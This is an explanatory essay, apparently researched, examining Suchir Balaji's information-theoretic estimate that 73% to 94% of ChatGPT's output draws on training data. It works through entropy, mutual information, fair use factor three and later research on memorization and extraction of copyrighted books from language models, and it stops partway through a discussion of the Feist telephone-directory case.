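# Suchir Balaji's information-theoretic estimate of how much generative models copy

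## What was Balaji trying to measure, and why in bits?

In October 2024 Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay on whether US copyright law lets companies train systems like OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, on other people's writing without permission. Most of the essay is familiar legal argument, but it also includes an unusual calculation. Balaji used tools from information theory, the mathematics of how much information a message can carry, to estimate how much of what ChatGPT writes comes from its training data. For a few sample answers, his estimate was 73% to 94%.

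Balaji worked at OpenAI for nearly four years, early on with WebGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and later organizing the huge datasets behind GPT-4. O'Brien (2024), in *OpenAI whistleblower found dead at home aged 26*, traces his doubts about copyright to that later work and to the lawsuits that newspapers and novelists were bringing at the time. Balaji's *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?* (2024) is dated 23 October, the day The New York Times published its interview with him. According to Ma (2024), in *OpenAI whistleblower found dead in San Francisco apartment*, OpenAI rejected the charge, saying that it built its models with publicly available data and kept to fair use, which it called "fair to creators, necessary for innovators, and critical for U.S. competitiveness". Balaji died in November 2024 without revising the analysis.

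Anyone can check the reasoning in Balaji's essay, because it doesn't depend on company secrets. Garfinkle and Schwartz (2025) note in *An OpenAI whistleblower was found dead in his apartment* that he disclosed no inside information. They also quote two intellectual property lawyers who thought his grasp of the law was shaky, though neither is quoted naming a particular mistake.

### Fair use and the amount taken

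If a court accepts a fair use defence, it finds no infringement, even though the defendant copied a protected work without permission. Congress wrote the doctrine into statute in 1976, and the section of the U.S. Code headed *Limitations on exclusive rights* lists four factors for courts to consider. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. The second is the nature of the copyrighted work, and copying from a novel is harder to defend than copying from a technical article. The third is the "amount and substantiality" of what the defendant took, relative to the whole original work. The fourth is the effect of the use on the original's market or value. Courts weigh all four case by case, and the U.S. Copyright Office warns in its *Fair Use Index* that no formula makes a set percentage of a work safe to take.

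Balaji thought that none of the four fair use factors favoured OpenAI in the case of ChatGPT. He started with factors four and one because they tend to matter most in practice, and argued that ChatGPT harms markets mainly by producing substitutes, such as an answer to a programming question that someone would otherwise have looked up on a forum. He left factor three for last because analysing it in general takes some mathematics.

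Balaji saw two ways to read factor three of the fair use test, which concerns how much of a work is used. If it applies to what goes into the model, the amount used is the whole of each work, because training involves making full copies of the works in the dataset, and the factor weighs against fair use. If it applies to what comes out, the amount used is close to zero, because ChatGPT's answers are almost never copies of anything in the training data, and the factor could weigh in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI's own case leans towards the output reading. The company calls training a "non-expressive" use in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a page it was still updating in autumn 2026 as that lawsuit went on. The term means roughly that training extracts patterns from text and does not exploit the author's expression.

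The input reading already goes against OpenAI. Balaji also considered the output reading, which is more generous to OpenAI, because he wanted to show that even this reading gives fair use no clear support.

### From creative choices to bits

Balaji's objection to the output reading starts from what copyright protects. If it protected only an author's exact words, anyone could get around it by changing a few of them. It must therefore protect something that survives small changes, and Balaji proposes that this is the author's creative choices.

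Balaji gives the example of a collage artist, who gains no copyright in other people's pictures but does gain one in the choices that went into arranging them. Section 103 of *Title 17* of the U.S. Code supports this by limiting the copyright in a compilation or derivative work to the material its author contributed. Justice O'Connor (1991) likewise held in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.*, a Supreme Court case about telephone directories, that nobody can own facts but an original selection or arrangement of them can be protected.

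Balaji then applies the idea to prose. A typical novelist arranges existing words rather than inventing new ones, and each word in the book is "a selection of one outcome from a range of possible outcomes". According to Balaji, copyright protects the sum of these selections.

That phrase is very close to the starting point of information theory. In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon wrote in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* that the significant aspect of a message is that it is "one selected from a set of possible messages". When all the messages in the set are equally likely, the information in picking one is the logarithm of their number. If the logarithm is to base 2, the unit is the bit, which is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Shannon gives the example of a teletype machine with 32 symbols, each of which represents five bits because five yes-or-no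 choices are enough to single out one symbol. Similarly, a novelist choosing between 32 equally plausible next words would make a five-bit choice. If copyright protects choices, and bits measure choices, it makes sense to ask how many of an original's bits appear in a later work.

The weakest step in the argument is probably the one about small changes. Courts can already catch a copyist who alters a few words, because they ask whether the new work is substantially similar to the protected expression in the old one. Balaji concedes in his opening sentence that generative models rarely produce anything substantially similar to their training inputs. His point about small changes therefore refutes only a crude version of the output reading, on which nothing but verbatim copying counts. It doesn't refute a more careful version, on which the lack of substantially similar outputs shows that little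 of the training data has gone into them. To answer that version, he needs the bolder claim that an output can carry authors' choices without resembling any one work. He makes this claim when he writes that the information may be "mixed in throughout the sample", and his measure is meant to detect it there.

Measuring choices in bits also leaves out meaning and creativity. Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. A count of bits reflects how many alternatives there were and how likely each was, not whether choosing among them took any creativity. A long series of coin tosses, for example, contains many bits even though it has no author. O'Connor, however, confined copyright protection to the parts of a work that are original to its author.

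### Entropy, mutual information and RMI

In real text the alternatives are hardly ever equally likely, so the count needs a more general form. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. Heads on a fair coin carries one bit, and an event with one chance in 1,024 carries ten. Entropy is the average of this quantity over everything that a random source X might produce:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

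A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per toss, because its tosses are easier to predict. A two-headed coin has an entropy of zero.

Written English is highly predictable. If a writer picked each character at random from the 26 letters and the space, the entropy would be log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits per character. Real text has far lower entropy because H often follows T and U nearly always follows Q. Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) defines the entropy of a language as the average number of binary digits per letter under the most efficient possible encoding. Balaji cites Shannon's estimate for English of roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, which would put a novel of 500,000 characters at between 300,000 and 650,000 bits. This measure suits Balaji's purpose because letters that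 involve no creative choice, such as the U after a Q, add almost nothing to the total.

Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty that remains about Y for someone who already knows X. To calculate it, take the entropy of Y separately for each possible value of X and average the results:

H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) H(Y|X = x)

The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is zero if Y is an exact copy of X, and equals H(Y) if Y is unrelated to X, because knowing X then doesn't reduce the uncertainty about Y.

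Mutual information is the difference between these two kinds of uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing the original, X, reduces uncertainty about the new work, Y. It is symmetric, so H(X) − H(X|Y) gives the same number as H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Balaji's own measure, relative mutual information or RMI, divides this by the information in the original:

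RMI = I(X;Y) / H(X)

Balaji pictures two overlapping circles, one for the information in the original and one for the information in the new work. RMI is the share of the original's circle that the overlap covers, from 0 to 100%. Dividing by the original's information follows the wording of factor three, under which courts compare the portion used with the copyrighted work as a whole. Dividing by the new work's information, H(Y), would instead measure how much of the new work is borrowed.

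### An example with eight coins

Let the original, X, be a record of eight tosses of a fair coin. Each toss adds one bit, so H(X) = 8 bits. Someone makes a new work, Y, by keeping the first four results and tossing the coin again for the last four.

Someone who has never seen the original would consider all 256 possible sequences equally likely in the new work, so H(Y) = 8 bits. Someone who has the original knows the first four results and is uncertain only about the four new tosses, so H(Y|X) = 4 bits. The mutual information is 8 − 4 = 4 bits, and RMI is 4/8, or 50%. This is the result one would want, because the new work contains half of the original's information.

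A side-by-side comparison gives a different answer. On average, two of the four re-tossed coins will land as they did before by luck, so about six of the eight positions, or 75%, will match. Mutual information leaves out the two lucky matches. Copyright law doesn't count coincidence as copying either. In O'Connor's example, two poets who don't know of each other write identical poems, and both poems count as original.

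Other ways of making the new work bring out what RMI responds to.

| How the new work comes about | H(Y) | H(Y\|X) | I(X;Y) | RMI | Original positions that match, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep four results, toss four again | 8 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 6 of 8 |
| Toss all eight again | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0% | 4 of 8 |
| Turn every coin over | 8 | 0 | 8 | 100% | 0 of 8 |
| Keep all eight, add eight new tosses | 16 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 8 of 8 |

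Turning over every coin produces a work that matches the original nowhere, but RMI is still 100% because anyone can recover the original by turning the coins back. This is the extreme case of Balaji's worry about small changes, since disguising a copy does not lower RMI if the disguise can be reversed. Adding new material does not lower it either. In the last row, the new work contains the whole original plus an equal amount of new material, and RMI is still 100%.

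### From coins to ChatGPT

The coin example is easy because the probabilities are given. A published novel is a single fixed text, which has no entropy on its own. Entropy is defined over a set of texts that might have existed, each with a probability, so calculating H(X) for a real work requires specifying those texts and their probabilities.

For generative AI, Balaji lets X stand for a possible training dataset and Y for a collection of model outputs. Training a model on X and sampling text from it replaces keeping some coins and tossing others. Factor three compares the portion used with one copyrighted work, but the denominator here, H(X), covers the whole dataset. An RMI of 50% could mean that the outputs contain half the information in every book, or all the information in half the books and none from the rest, a difference that would matter a great deal to an individual author.

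The three quantities in the formula also differ in how easy they are to estimate. H(Y|X) is the randomness in the outputs of a model trained on one particular dataset. Balaji considers this usually easy to estimate, because a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text. He calls H(X), the true entropy of the training data, hard but possible to estimate. H(Y) is the entropy of the outputs pooled over all the datasets the developer might have used, each with its own trained model, and he accepts that estimating it is intractable. He needed H(Y) to calculate the mutual information in the formula's numerator, so he had to make an assumption in place of an estimate.

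## How does he reach 73% to 94%?

Balaji assumed that the pooled outputs have at least as much entropy as the training data, or H(Y) ≥ H(X). This let him drop H(Y) from the formula and get a minimum value for RMI that depends only on the two quantities he thought possible to estimate.

### The lower bound

Stored copies of the essay have lost the images that held its formulas, so the algebra here follows the sentences around them. It starts from the definition of RMI, with the mutual information written out:

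RMI = [H(Y) − H(Y|X)] / H(X)

If H(Y) ≥ H(X), putting H(X) in place of H(Y) either lowers the numerator or leaves it unchanged:

RMI ≥ [H(X) − H(Y|X)] / H(X)

Dividing through by H(X) gives the bound:

RMI ≥ 1 − H(Y|X) / H(X)

If the outputs of a trained model are a quarter as random as the training data, for example, RMI is at least 75%.

This minimum can equal the true value or fall far below it, so a low result doesn't show that little was taken. In the eight-coin example, if someone keeps four results and tosses the other four coins again, H(Y) and H(X) are both 8 bits, and the minimum is 50%, which is the true RMI. If they keep all eight results and add eight new tosses, H(Y|X) is 8 bits and the minimum is zero, although the true RMI is 100%.

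Balaji gives several reasons for the assumption. A model that fits its training distribution perfectly writes text with the same statistics as that distribution, so H(Y) equals H(X). It would write the same kind of text whichever sample it had trained on, so H(Y|X) equals H(Y) and RMI is zero. H(Y) also equals H(X) for a model that memorizes its training data, because its outputs vary from dataset to dataset exactly as much as the datasets do. This model has no randomness left once X is fixed, so its RMI is 100%. A model that fits its data poorly may add noise, which could push H(Y) above H(X).

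Later measurements support the point about noise. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, had base models (those without post-training) continue Wikipedia passages and stories. The entropy of the models' text was much higher than their average loss on the human continuations, which is an upper bound on the entropy of human text. Since H(Y) can't be smaller than H(Y|X), Balaji's assumption looks safe for models like these. But when H(Y|X) exceeds H(X), the bound is negative and therefore useless. It is informative only when something has made a model's outputs more predictable than human writing.

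Balaji thought that developers make outputs more predictable because randomness in sampling can produce incoherent text and hallucinations. His intuition was that low-entropy outputs are more likely to include information from the training data. Regurgitation is the extreme case, in which the output is not random at all.

A few ChatGPT answers are far too short to contain 73% of the information in a huge dataset, so the calculation makes sense only for equal lengths of text. Balaji therefore works in bits per character and describes the result as a share of the outputs. The same assumption, that H(Y) ≥ H(X), justifies this description, because it makes the share of the outputs' information that comes from X, 1 − H(Y|X)/H(Y), at least as large as his bound. Factor three, however, concerns the portion of the original work, not of the outputs.

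### Where the 0.95 bits come from

H(Y|X) is easy to estimate from the probabilities of tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Using logprobs*, a guide to the company's programming interface, explains how developers can read the logarithm of a token's probability, which is zero when the probability is 100%. A token with a probability of 99% carries about 0.015 bits of information. Averaging the bits over many tokens gives an estimate of the entropy.

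Balaji used the entropy of English to estimate H(X), the entropy of the training data. In his first demonstration, he used 0.95 bits per character, the midpoint of Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3.

Shannon got that range from a guessing game. A subject guessed a passage one letter at a time, with the space as a 27th letter, and kept guessing each letter until it was right. Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took. This list contains as much information as the passage, because an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses, could use it to recover the text. If most of the numbers are ones, the passage was easy to predict and contains little information.

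*Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* took its samples from one biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, their first guess was right 80 times out of 100. Shannon's upper limit of 1.3 bits is the entropy of the guess numbers when they are treated as independent of each other. His lower limit of 0.6 bits is the smallest entropy the text could have if an ideal guesser got the same results.

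Shannon warned of considerable sampling error. He also expected that structure spanning paragraphs and chapters might make English even more predictable, though the results would then depend more on the type of text. Nothing in his method makes the midpoint more likely than any other value between the limits.

### GPT-2 and Shakespeare

Balaji first tried the idea on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which he fine-tuned on some of Shakespeare's works. He then prompted it with "First Citizen:" and coloured each token of the output by its entropy.

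After one pass through the training text, the model's continuations were novel and high in entropy, but incoherent. After five passes, they mixed memorized passages with new ones. After ten, the model had memorized the opening of *Coriolanus* and regurgitated it.

This is the more convincing of his two demonstrations because he had the training text and could check the output against it. It shows entropy falling as memorization rises, at least for one small model and one prompt. However, 0.95 bits may be too low a value of H(X) for Shakespeare. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that poetry is much harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia articles. If the same is true of Shakespeare's verse, H(X) should be higher, and Balaji's bound understates the share from the training data.

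### ChatGPT's answers

Developers try not to repeat data as heavily as in the Shakespeare example, and Balaji thought ChatGPT's low entropy came mainly from RLHF, post-training that uses human feedback. One of RLHF's goals is to reduce hallucinations, and a model with no randomness could easily avoid them. He noted that such a model would act as a database for looking up its training data.

He put a few queries to ChatGPT, measured the entropy of each token in the answers, and arrived at 73% to 94%. If he again used 0.95 bits for English, as seems likely, the entropy of the answers follows by working backwards:

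0.95 × (1 − 0.73) ≈ 0.26 bits per character

0.95 × (1 − 0.94) ≈ 0.06 bits per character

English text averages roughly four to five characters per token, so the first figure comes to a little over one bit per token, or about the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The second comes to about a quarter of a bit, or about the uncertainty of flipping a coin that lands heads 96 times in 100.

Some of the answers were jokes, which ChatGPT produced almost deterministically. Balaji concluded that it had memorized them all, though he didn't have the training data to check. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), a paper on computer-written humour, cites an experiment by Jentzsch and Kersting in which over 90% of 1,008 ChatGPT jokes were repeats of the same 25. Picking one of 25 equally likely jokes takes about 4.6 bits, or 0.06 bits per character for an 80-character joke, which would put the joke at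 the top of Balaji's range. The repetition shows that ChatGPT had a small stock of jokes, but doesn't by itself show where they came from.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) provides better evidence that post-training lowers entropy. It measured a model's branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, which equals 2 raised to the power of the entropy per token in bits. Post-training typically cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five, and at the start of an answer it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2.

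Reinforcement learning may account for less of the drop in output variety than Balaji suggested. In one set of models that Yang and colleagues tested on story writing, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning then lowered it only to 2.17. In another family of models, which stage lowered it more depended on the model's size.

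These figures also show how strongly post-training affects Balaji's estimate. At four characters per token, branching factors of 4.05 and 2.17 correspond to about 0.50 and 0.28 bits per character. If English has an entropy of 0.95 bits per character, his bound would rise from about 47% to 71%, even though the model's large text collection hasn't changed.

### How much depends on the entropy of English

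The bound falls if a lower value is chosen for H(X). A lower value means that English is more predictable in general, so a predictable answer is weaker evidence that its content came from the training data.

Estimates of the entropy of English have changed less than one might expect since 1951. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports that nobody improved on Shannon's method until 1978, when Cover and King had people gamble on the next letter and lowered the upper limit to 1.25 bits.

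Researchers can now use language models for the guessing game. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran a large model over 925 Reddit stories and found an average of 2.56 nats, or about 3.7 bits, per token. That is 0.92 bits per character at four characters per token, which is very close to Balaji's figure, and 1.23 at three. Both are upper bounds on the text's entropy, because the model's imperfect predictions raise the measured value.

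Other recent work suggests lower figures. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports 0.77 bits per character for human prose from Project Gutenberg, using a statistical method that needs no language model. Scheibner and colleagues got results within Shannon's limits with 100 characters of context, but their figure for web text kept falling as they increased the context to about 10,000 characters, the most they could measure. One explanation they consider would require an underlying entropy of less than half a bit per character.

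The table keeps the entropy of ChatGPT's answers at the values worked out above and changes only the entropy of English.

| Entropy of English (bits per character) | Basis | Least predictable answer | Most predictable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Possibility raised by Scheibner and colleagues | 49% | 89% |
| 0.60 | Shannon's lower limit | 57% | 91% |
| 0.77 | *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* | 67% | 93% |
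| 0.92 | Zhong and colleagues, at four characters per token | 72% | 94% |
| 0.95 | Balaji's value | 73% | 94% |
| 1.30 | Shannon's upper limit | 80% | 96% |

The 94% figure hardly changes under any plausible value for the entropy of English, because the answer behind it has almost no entropy. The 73% figure is much less stable. It varies from 57% to 80% within Shannon's limits for English, so its second digit has little meaning.

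The comparison would also be fairer if both entropies came from the same model with the same amount of context. Shannon's subject was a person who could see 100 letters, whereas ChatGPT's probabilities are based on the question and everything it has written so far.

### What Balaji concludes from the number

Balaji calls this a "pretty rough analysis" and treats exact measurement as an open research question. He also warns that his range could be too high if RLHF has pushed H(Y) below H(X), because the bound would then no longer hold.

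Suppose post-training made ChatGPT's style so uniform that H(Y) fell to 0.5 bits per character, while English stayed at 0.95. For the least predictable answer, the mutual information would be 0.5 − 0.26 = 0.24 bits per character, and RMI would be about 26% instead of 73%. For the most predictable answer, RMI would be about 47% instead of 94%. There is weak evidence of such a drop. In *Entropy in Large Language Models*, Scharringhausen (2026) found lower entropy in the combined output of 18 models than in written American English, but extrapolated from contexts of at most six characters and had too little text to sample even those properly.

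Balaji claims only that the amount of training information in the outputs is "non-trivial", and that even the more generous reading of factor three therefore doesn't clearly support fair use. This conclusion doesn't require a figure anywhere near 73%. Uncertainty about the entropy of English doesn't undermine it either, because the bound stays above zero for every answer as long as English has more than 0.26 bits of entropy per character, less than half of Shannon's lower limit. But the conclusion does depend on H(Y) being well above H(Y|X), and H(Y) is the only quantity he had no way to measure.

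## Does a predictable output show copying?

RMI is 100% for a model that only memorizes and close to zero for one that has learned English without depending on any particular sample. Both values are sensible, and Balaji's lower bound is correct in both cases. Between these extremes, a model's answers can be predictable for reasons other than copying.

Nobody appears to have published a detailed rebuttal of the calculation. Bernoff writes in *Suchir Balaji asks*, a blog commentary on the essay, that the technical illustration charmed him, but he doesn't test the numbers. Sag's *The Fallacy of Compression* criticizes the related claim that training merely compresses authors' expression into a model, but it isn't a reply to Balaji. The main objections to the calculation follow from the definitions of entropy and mutual information.

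### The "Paris" problem

Suppose a chatbot would name Paris as the capital of France whichever large dataset it was trained on. The answer never varies, so H(Y) and H(Y|X) are both zero, and the mutual information is therefore zero too. But the bound is 1 − 0/H(X), or 100%.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes H(Y) ≥ H(X), and here H(Y) is zero. Balaji could fairly answer that this assumption rules the case out, and that Y stands for a large collection of outputs, which vary a great deal even if each question has a fixed answer.

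Much of that variety comes from the users' questions, though. If Q is the prompt, a model's token probabilities measure H(Y|X,Q), the uncertainty that remains when both the dataset and the prompt are known. Subtracting this from H(Y) mixes two sources of information:

H(Y) − H(Y|X,Q) = I(Y;Q) + I(X;Y|Q)

The first term on the right is what the answer owes to the prompt, and the second is what it owes to the dataset once the prompt is fixed. If a user pastes in a paragraph and asks the chatbot to repeat it, the first term is large and the second is zero. The right quantity for measuring use of the training data is therefore the second term alone:

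I(X;Y|Q) = H(Y|Q) − H(Y|X,Q)

Here H(Y|Q) is the uncertainty of someone who knows the question but not which dataset the model learned from.

Suppose that models respond to a certain prompt with one of only 32 jokes, all equally likely and each 80 characters long. Ordinary English of that length contains about 76 bits, at 0.95 bits per character.

| How the model answers | H(Y\|Q), bits | H(Y\|X,Q), bits | Information from the dataset, bits | Lower bound on RMI |
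|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tells the same joke, whatever the dataset | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Always tells one joke, but the dataset determines which | 5 | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| Picks from four jokes, and the dataset determines which four | 5 | 2 | 3 | 97% |
| Picks from all 32 jokes, whatever the dataset | 5 | 5 | 0 | 93% |

The bound is at least 93% in every row, including the two in which the dataset makes no difference. One model's probabilities give only H(Y|X,Q), which is zero in both of the first two rows, so we can't use them to distinguish those cases.

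Sampling settings cause a similar problem. A developer can set any model to always pick its most likely next token, which removes all randomness from the output and makes the bound 100% for every prompt. The bound for the GPT-2 model that wrote incoherent Shakespeare after one pass through the text would rise to 100% without any change to the model's weights. In Balaji's defence, chance plays no part in what such a model writes, so any variation between models must come from their training. But a bound of 100% doesn't measure how much variation there is, so the output could still contain very little information from the training data.

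Mutual information compares possible datasets with each other, so it leaves out whatever they all have in common, including the training text about France that the model needed to answer "Paris". This can also make RMI too low. If every plausible dataset contained the same famous poem and every model recited it on request, the mutual information would be zero even though the models had copied the whole poem.

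### Do the pooled outputs vary as much as English?

Testing H(Y) ≥ H(X) directly would require training many large models on separate datasets and pooling their answers, which would be enormously expensive. Comparing existing models from different developers is a rough substitute.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each model they tested to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations. They compared the answers using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Unrelated answers have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, but answers from the same model averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

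These scores overstate the sameness. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt also scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither team collected human answers for comparison.

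One re-analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues is closer to a measurement of entropy. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and had a language model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Among the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, pooled across the models, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, or about 0.9 bits, which is less information than a fair coin toss carries.

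This doesn't prove that H(Y|Q) is lower for models than for people. The wording of each metaphor adds bits, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and people might also choose rivers. The models' training data probably overlap, which could make their answers more alike than those of models trained on separate datasets. But if models from three companies mostly choose the river, the choice is weak evidence of which dataset a model learned from, much like the answer "Paris".

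Whether H(Y) is above or below H(X) probably depends on the model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's outputs can be less or more diverse than the data it is meant to imitate, depending on the model and the dataset. Balaji's assumption is much less safe for chatbots like ChatGPT than for the base models that Cao and colleagues tested.

### Typical answers

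Post-training can make answers predictable without adding any text for the model to copy. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this effect to human raters, who tend to prefer familiar text. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer that had the higher probability under a base model.

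*Verbalized Sampling* also derives what this preference does to a model. Let α be the weight that raters give to familiarity, and β the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its base version during post-training. Among equally good answers, the ideal result of the training is:

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability toward answers that were already common. Suppose three equally good answers have base probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, with an entropy of 1.30 bits. If γ is 5, the first answer rises to 97%, the second falls to 3%, the third almost disappears, and the entropy drops to 0.20 bits. Under Balaji's bound, this 85% drop would count as a large increase in information from the training data.

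Changing the prompt can undo part of the drop in diversity. In the paper's main example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee told the same joke every time. When asked once for five jokes with their probabilities, it told five different ones. In creative writing, this kind of prompt increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The model's weights and training data stayed the same, so what the model took from its data does not alone determine the entropy of its output.

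The developer's choice of post-training data also affects how varied a model's outputs are. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed 13 models in the open Olmo 3 family across 15 tasks. Two branches went through the same sequence of training methods with different data, and lost diversity differently.

Research on post-training gives Balaji some support. Yang and colleagues gave base models a short opening in the style of a chatbot, and the entropy of what followed dropped quickly. They suggest that post-training mainly steers a model towards predictable continuations it had already learned. If so, predictable answers do come from the original training data in a broad sense. But the most typical answer is usually one that many texts share, so it may owe little to any one of them. Yang and colleagues also found that models often become more predictable as an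 answer gets longer, with or without post-training, so Balaji's percentages may partly reflect the length of his examples.

Balaji's claim about jokes is his best supported. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) found that four puns, about a scarecrow, a tomato, a maths book and atoms, made up about half of ChatGPT's 1,008 jokes. All 25 of the most frequent jokes already existed, and an ordinary internet search found them in the same wording. ChatGPT had very probably memorized them, as Balaji said, but the evidence is the search, not the low entropy. Since these jokes are on many websites, almost any large dataset would contain them, and the mutual information would be close to zero despite the copying.

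### A share of the output or of the original

Even if 73% of an answer were copied, the copied part would be a tiny share of the training data. By Shannon's upper limit, a 1,000-character answer contains at most about 1,300 bits, or about a billionth of the roughly 10¹² bits in a trillion-character dataset.

Balaji defined Y as a collection of outputs, which can be very large for a popular chatbot, but a model's outputs can't contain more information about its training data than the model itself does. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It takes up about 32 gigabytes, or 2.6 × 10¹¹ bits, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At four characters per token and 0.95 bits per character, its training data contain about 5.7 × 10¹³ bits. For this model, RMI as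 Balaji defined it could never exceed about 0.5%, however many answers the model wrote.

The practical limit is probably lower. Morris and colleagues measured how much models can store by training them on random sequences, which can only be memorized because they contain no patterns. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. If this holds for much larger models than they tested, the 8-billion-parameter model can store about 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 0.05% of the information in its training data.

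The same model could still, in principle, store about 60,000 complete novels, if each has 500,000 characters and takes up about 475,000 bits.

### Training with and without a text

To find out what a model took from a particular text, one would train two models that differ only in whether their data include that text. The information gained from the text is the difference in how well the two models predict it:

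bits gained = log₂(1/p without) − log₂(1/p with)

Each p is the probability that one of the models gives to the author's actual words. Suppose a 50-token passage takes 190 bits to encode with the model that wasn't trained on it, and 10 bits with the model that was. Training on the passage then accounts for the 180-bit difference. "Paris" takes almost no bits with either model, so the difference is close to zero. The test also works for the famous poem, as long as one model's training data contains no copies of it.

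This comparison avoids the main problem with Balaji's estimate because it starts from the author's words. Balaji measured how predictable ChatGPT's own answers were, and an answer can be highly predictable even if no author wrote it.

Researchers call the result of such a test counterfactual memorization. Morris and colleagues treat it as one case of a broader definition of memorization: the information a model has about a text beyond what a reference model already provides. A model that correctly calculates 2¹⁰⁰, for example, may be good at arithmetic, even if the calculation was in its training data.

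They applied the definition to deduplicated web text, using models of various sizes. Memorization increased with the size of the training set until the models were full, then decreased as they began to learn general patterns. With very small training sets, a model given the first 32 tokens of a training sequence could always complete it exactly. With large ones, the success rate fell to almost exactly the rate for sequences the model had never seen, so even a verbatim match can come from generalization.

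Two features of the experiment probably make memorization look rarer than it is in commercial models. The reference models had trained on larger datasets that included the same text, so they weren't models trained without it. The experiment also removed duplicates, which takes away the repetition that makes popular works easy to memorize.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, studied individual books instead. They tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. Starting at a new point about every ten characters in each book, they gave the model 50 tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%.

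A 0.1% probability threshold is strict for a 50-token passage. An outcome with that probability carries about 10 bits of information, whereas 50 tokens of ordinary English carry about 190 bits, at 0.95 bits per character. A passage therefore meets the threshold only if the model, given the preceding text, has at least about 95% of the information needed to reproduce it.

Retraining large models without particular books would be very expensive, so Cooper and colleagues used two approximations. They tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on books from the collection. For one, a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, they extracted only widely repeated passages, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. They also tested Meta's Llama models on four books published after their training ended, and extracted only copyright notices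 and popular quotes. These results make it unlikely that the method counts ordinary fluency as memorization, although the comparison is imperfect because Phi 4 differs from Llama in many ways besides the books it trained on.

The results varied widely between books and models. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about half of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other developers had memorized 4% and 6%. For *Beloved*, the share extracted from Llama rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the prompts were 800 tokens long. In the most extreme case, Cooper and colleagues started Llama with "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it generate a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages of the first Harry Potter book.

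An average extraction rate can be very different from the rate for a particular book. Across random passages from Books3, the rate for Llama 3.1 70B was about 0.6%. It was similarly low, at less than 0.4%, for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, but about 96% for Harry Potter.

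## Can copyright law use a count of bits?

Extraction tests come closer than RMI to what courts weigh under factor three, because they compare a model's output with one book at a time. But a court would also need to know whether the copied text was protected expression and how important it was to the book, and counting bits or matching words can't determine either.

### Facts carry bits too

Copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts, ideas or methods it conveys. Mutual information counts expression and content together, and facts can account for many of the bits because they are often hard to predict.

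In *Feist*, the Supreme Court held that Feist had copied nothing original from Rural's telephone directory, although 1,309 listings in Feist's directory were identical to Rural's. Even if only the last four digits of each number were unpredictable, each number would carry log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, and all 1,309 would carry about 17,400 bits. At Balaji's 0.95 bits per character, that is as much information as about 18,000 characters of prose.

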